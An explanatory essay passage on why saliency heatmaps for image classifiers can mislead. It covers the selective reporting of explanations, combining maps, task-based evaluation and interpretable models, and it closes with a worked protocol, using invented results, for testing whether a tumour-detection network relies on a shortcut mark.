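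In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a model refuses a loan to a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. It would have accepted a man with an income of €28,000, which changes two features, or a woman of 31 with a permanent job and an income of €26,000, which changes three. The first explanation ranks first if the criterion is the fewest changes, but it reveals that the model uses gender. The provider can switch to a common measure of distance, under which the second explanation is closer (1.025 against 1.044), then report that explanation and truthfully say that it ranks first. Hinns and colleagues call this concealment "omittance".

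They considered three levels of access:

- **Everything the provider declares.** The auditor has the code, model, seeds and criterion. In one test, a provider secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the stated criterion was distance, the auditor could see the mismatch in the first ten cases. When it was the number of changes, the first ten cases looked clean, and the first 100 contained eight mismatches.
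- **Part of the procedure.** The auditor may not know the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues ran 100 pairs of tests, with and without the secret restriction. In 25 pairs, the restricted version changed fewer features on average, so cherry-picking did not reliably make the explanations look worse.
- **Only the explanations.** Detection is practically impossible in almost all realistic cases.

Even with full access, an auditor who reruns the declared procedure and gets the same explanation can't tell whether the provider tried other procedures first. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the choices through predeclared seeds and shared standards for each field, instead of relying on later detection.

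Omittance applies readily to heatmaps. A researcher can pick a map that highlights the tumour, find a metric on which it scores best, and report that metric as the selection criterion. CAMs make other parts of the problem easier. Most CAM methods use no random numbers, and an auditor who has the network and image can make all 128 maps from the earlier count. If half of them highlight the mark, the published map is weak evidence, whether or not the researcher ever saw the others.

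Publishing a dated plan before making any maps would make omission harder, but it would constrain researchers less than it does in a clinical trial. A trial's results do not exist when the researchers register their plan, but anyone with a trained network can make a heatmap in seconds, look at it, and then write the plan. The safeguard would be stronger if someone else withheld the images until the researcher submitted the plan.

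### Combining the maps

In *MetaCAM*, Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid choosing a single method by combining up to 11. Their software rescales each map to between 0 and 1, adds the maps together, keeps the k% of pixels with the highest totals and sets the rest to zero. If one method highlights the wrong area, low values from the other methods should keep that area's total down.

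This works best when the methods make independent errors. If each of n maps has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging ten maps with uncorrelated errors reduces the variance to 0.1σ², so a typical error shrinks by about two-thirds. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.82σ², and a typical error shrinks by 9%. CAM methods tend to share errors, so averaging their maps probably helps only a little.

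Averaging the maps does not remove an error that most methods share. Suppose a network relies on the mark and not the tumour. Eight methods give the tumour a value of 1 and the mark 0.5, while two faithful methods give the tumour 0 and the mark 1. The average is 0.8 for the tumour and 0.6 for the mark, so the combined map wrongly ranks the tumour higher. It may also persuade readers more than any single map, because it appears to represent a consensus.

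MetaCAM also has settings. The user must choose k and one of 2,047 possible combinations of eleven methods. Kaczmarek and colleagues sorted most of the methods into six groups, tested all 64 ways of including or leaving out each group, and chose the k that gave the best ROAD score for each image. They also evaluated each map by its ROAD score on that same image.

One MetaCAM result shows why this is a problem. For the cat in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the initial best combination scored 0.295. Adding a map of random noise raised the score to 0.314. Adding Eigen-CAM, which highlighted the dog, raised it to 0.393, the figure in the paper's abstract. The 11 individual methods scored between −0.101 and 0.172 without a threshold, and MetaCAM still scored highest when each method used its own best threshold.

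Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that bad maps force the combination down to the few pixels on which the good maps agree most strongly. The best k did fall from 19 to 10 with Eigen-CAM and to 15 with noise. But each added map also gives the search more candidates, which tends to raise the highest score. Either way, a random map contains no information about the network, so the gain from adding it cannot come from new information about what the network used.

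Choosing the methods in advance and averaging their maps with equal weights would avoid the search and reduce the researcher's freedom, though it could not guarantee a faithful map. In their 2026 review, Eshghi and colleagues credit MetaCAM with better robustness and ROAD scores, but note that it still depends on which methods the user includes, much as the Mean Resilience Rank depends on the chosen settings.

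### Judging a map by its task

Another response is to stop looking for a method that is best in general. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, found the same three stages in research on explanations for images, text and graphs. First, researchers introduce a method and demonstrate it in a simple setting. Then later experiments cast doubt on it. Finally, further tests contradict one another, and nobody can tell a user which version to trust for a particular purpose.

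Research on text followed this pattern with attention weights. In 2019, one group argued that these weights are not explanations, because very different weights could produce nearly the same output. Another group replied that year that a fairer test, training a complete alternative model, found weights that differed less from the originals. The dispute was still open when Chaszczewicz concluded that no metric or sanity check can validate an explanation method independently of the task.

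The interviews by Boggust and colleagues support this view, because participants wanted things that no single map could provide. A computational biologist wanted maps with few highlighted features, since colleagues might otherwise have to check interactions between hundreds of amino acids. A developer of saliency methods wanted to see every relevant feature, because a sparse map might hide a shortcut.

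Innani and colleagues match explanation methods to five questions: where the model focused, how much each feature contributed, whether a region influenced the output, why the model decided as it did in clinical terms, and what would reverse the prediction. They recommend CAM and Grad-CAM for the first question. For the third, they recommend changing the region and measuring the output. A researcher who wants to know whether a network relies on a mark is asking the third question, so by their advice Grad-CAM alone is unsuitable.

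Judging by task can also reintroduce bias. If the task is to reassure a radiologist, a map that highlights the tumour does it well whether or not the network used the tumour. A researcher can choose the task after seeing the map, just as the loan provider chose the criterion. Some errors, such as highlighting a strip of the image that cannot affect the output, are errors for any purpose that requires knowing what the network used.

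Defining the task as a decision with a right answer avoids most of this. Suppose hospital reviewers have to decide whether to approve a network. An experimenter could train ten networks that rely on the mark and ten that do not, and confirm this by changing the mark. Reviewers who don't know which is which would then judge the networks with and without heatmaps. If reviewers with heatmaps approved nine of the ten sound networks and eight of the ten faulty ones, the maps would be nearly useless for this decision, however well they scored on deletion. However, the test requires training 20 networks and recruiting qualified reviewers, and the result might not hold for a different kind of shortcut.

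### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that important decisions should rest on models that people can understand directly. Any separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. A user who knows that the explanation is right 90% of the time still cannot tell which 10% to distrust.

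Rudin adds that even a correct saliency map shows which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them. In one example, a photograph of a dog produces almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Rudin objects to papers that show a map only for the correct class, because readers cannot see that the maps for wrong classes look just as convincing.

Rudin rejects the common assumption that simpler models are less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, different algorithms' performance varied by at most 1% on the same data, and being able to understand the model and correct the data helped more. In criminal justice, three rules based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses over 130 factors. Both examples use tables of meaningful features rather than images. Rudin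 accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but argues that some forms of it can be built into image models without losing accuracy.

The argument that explanations must be wrong does not rule out all heatmaps. A map can leave out most of what a network does and still correctly show one thing, such as whether the score depends on the mark. On a suitable network, HiResCAM gives each position's exact contribution to the class score. The objection about "where" and "how" is harder to answer, because even an exact map does not show what the feature maps detect at each position.

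A model's built-in explanations need testing too, as the dispute over attention weights shows. Innani and colleagues consider concept-bottleneck models more promising. These first predict features that a pathologist would recognise, such as a type of gland, and then use them to make the diagnosis. But experts have to label the concepts, which is expensive, and they do not always agree. In August 2026, Innani and colleagues still found few strong examples in pathology. The model could also still rely on a shortcut to predict a concept. If the mark appears on every scan with an irregular tumour border, the part of the model meant to detect irregular borders may detect the mark instead.

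Other critics of heatmaps would keep the complicated models and rely on evidence that the models work. Innani and colleagues cite a European Society for Medical Oncology panel of 37 experts, which classed performance and generalisability as essential for AI biomarkers but explainability as only recommended. They also cite Ghassemi and colleagues, who argue that current methods often give false hope of explaining predictions for individual patients. On this view, a tool that performs reproducibly in clinical trials does not need an explanation for every prediction.

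Innani and colleagues take a middle position that explanations are not always necessary but help build trust in early use, high-stakes decisions and regulatory review. Trials are good evidence, but, like tests on held-out scans, they expose a shortcut only if the cases tested break the link between the shortcut and the disease.

### Heatmaps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues would reserve saliency maps for exploration. In 2019 they suggested a template for turning a map into a testable claim: a set of concepts is highlighted, so the agent has learned a representation, which results in a behaviour. For the X-rays, this might read: "The mark is highlighted, so the network has learned to detect the mark, which makes it report a tumour when the mark is present." The last part is a prediction that can be tested without another heatmap.

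They also distinguish three kinds of edit that a test might use. A distortion changes the pixels without changing anything meaningful, as adversarial noise does. A semantics-preserving edit changes the scene but keeps the concept of interest intact, such as mirroring the wall of bricks in Breakout. A "fat-hand" edit accidentally changes something else that matters. For example, if erasing a mark also removes part of a rib, a fall in the score could be due to the change to the rib.

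Selecting among maps is much less harmful when they are used for exploration. A researcher can try all 128 maps, follow up the strangest one and test the resulting hypothesis on new images. The test provides the evidence, so it does not matter how many maps the researcher tried first, provided they count and report every test. If a paper presents the selected map itself as evidence, the same search makes that evidence unreliable.

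A survey by Atrey and colleagues found that many researchers stop before the test. Exploration can also be biased, because someone who sees only maps of the tumour may never think to test the mark. Innani and colleagues suggest that such habits will be hard to change, since researchers used to asking whether a heatmap looks reasonable would have to adopt quantitative tests.

### A protocol for the tumour and the mark

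Researchers can combine several of these remedies to find out whether a network relies on the tumour, the mark or both. The plan below is an illustration with invented results, not an established standard.

| Step | Bias or error it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the rival hypotheses and what each predicts | Treating any result as support for a favourite belief | A few hours, and an expert to suggest other cues |
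| Fix the methods, settings and edits | Changing the analysis after an unwelcome result | Extra networks for a dry run, and the risk of fixing a poor choice |
| Draw the images at random | Showing only the scans that fit the story | Less attractive figures |
| Show every planned map | Publishing only the best-looking map | More space, and results that are harder to read |
| Repeat the maps on random networks | Crediting training for heat that any network would produce | A great deal of computation |
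| Remove the mark and measure the output | Mistaking a plausible map for a faithful one | Careful editing and control edits |

The researcher begins with the four hypotheses set out earlier: the network uses only the tumour, only the mark, either one, or both together. Each predicts a different pattern of results from removing the mark, removing the tumour and adding the mark to healthy scans. The researcher also decides in advance that an average change of at least 0.30 beyond the control edit will count as reliance, a change below 0.05 as none, and anything between as unclear.

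The plan then specifies the checkpoint, the target class, whether to use the raw score or the probability, and every heatmap setting. It includes Grad-CAM and Score-CAM at two layers each, for four maps per scan. This follows the advice of Innani and colleagues to show both a gradient-based and a perturbation-based method. The researcher tests these choices on a network with a planted cross, and keeps the scans used for tuning separate from those used for reporting. If a setting later proves unusable, the researcher may change it but reports both versions.

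A random-number generator with a published seed picks 100 scans with both a tumour and a mark, and 100 healthy scans without a mark, all from different patients. The selection includes scans that the network misclassifies. The paper's main figure shows the first few scans drawn, and a supplement shows all four maps for all 100 tumour scans.

Suppose that Grad-CAM's peak at the last layer falls on the tumour in 70 of the 100 tumour scans, which would normally make a persuasive figure. The researcher then makes the same maps with 99 random networks, as the dead-salmon paper recommends, and 30 of them put the peak on the tumour in at least 70 scans. The p-value is (1 + 30)/(1 + 99) = 0.31, so the result may have had nothing to do with training. Score-CAM takes much more computation to check. With 512 feature maps at each of the two layers, even 20 random networks would take 2 × 100 × 20 × 512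 runs, or about two million.

For the final step, Innani and colleagues advise using realistic edits, such as filling the area with neighbouring tissue or blurring it, and avoiding solid patches. The researcher fills in the mark on each tumour scan, and separately fills in the tumour. A control edit changes an area of the same size that contains neither cue. On the healthy scans, the researcher pastes in a real mark, with a neutral patch as the control. These are the average tumour probabilities:

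| Edit | After the edit | After the control edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the mark | 0.35 | 0.88 | −0.53 |
| Remove the tumour | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.03 |
| Add the mark to healthy scans | 0.62 | 0.10 | +0.52 |

Only the second hypothesis, that the network uses the mark alone, fits all three rows. A network that used only the tumour, or that could use either cue, would have kept its high score without the mark. If it had needed both cues, its score would have dropped without the tumour. The Grad-CAM figure was therefore misleading, and the plan had already specified which result would count if the figure and the scores conflicted.

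The network could still use the tumour on a few scans without the averages showing it, so the paper should also show the change for each scan. Someone also has to check the protocol's 600 edited images, including the controls, for visible seams without knowing how the network scored them.

A researcher who already suspects the mark and has little time could skip the heatmaps and go straight from the written predictions to the random images and the edits. The heatmaps are more useful when nobody suspects a particular feature yet. If they repeatedly highlight something missing from the list of hypotheses, such as the edge of the scan, the researcher can add it to the list and test it on a new set of images.
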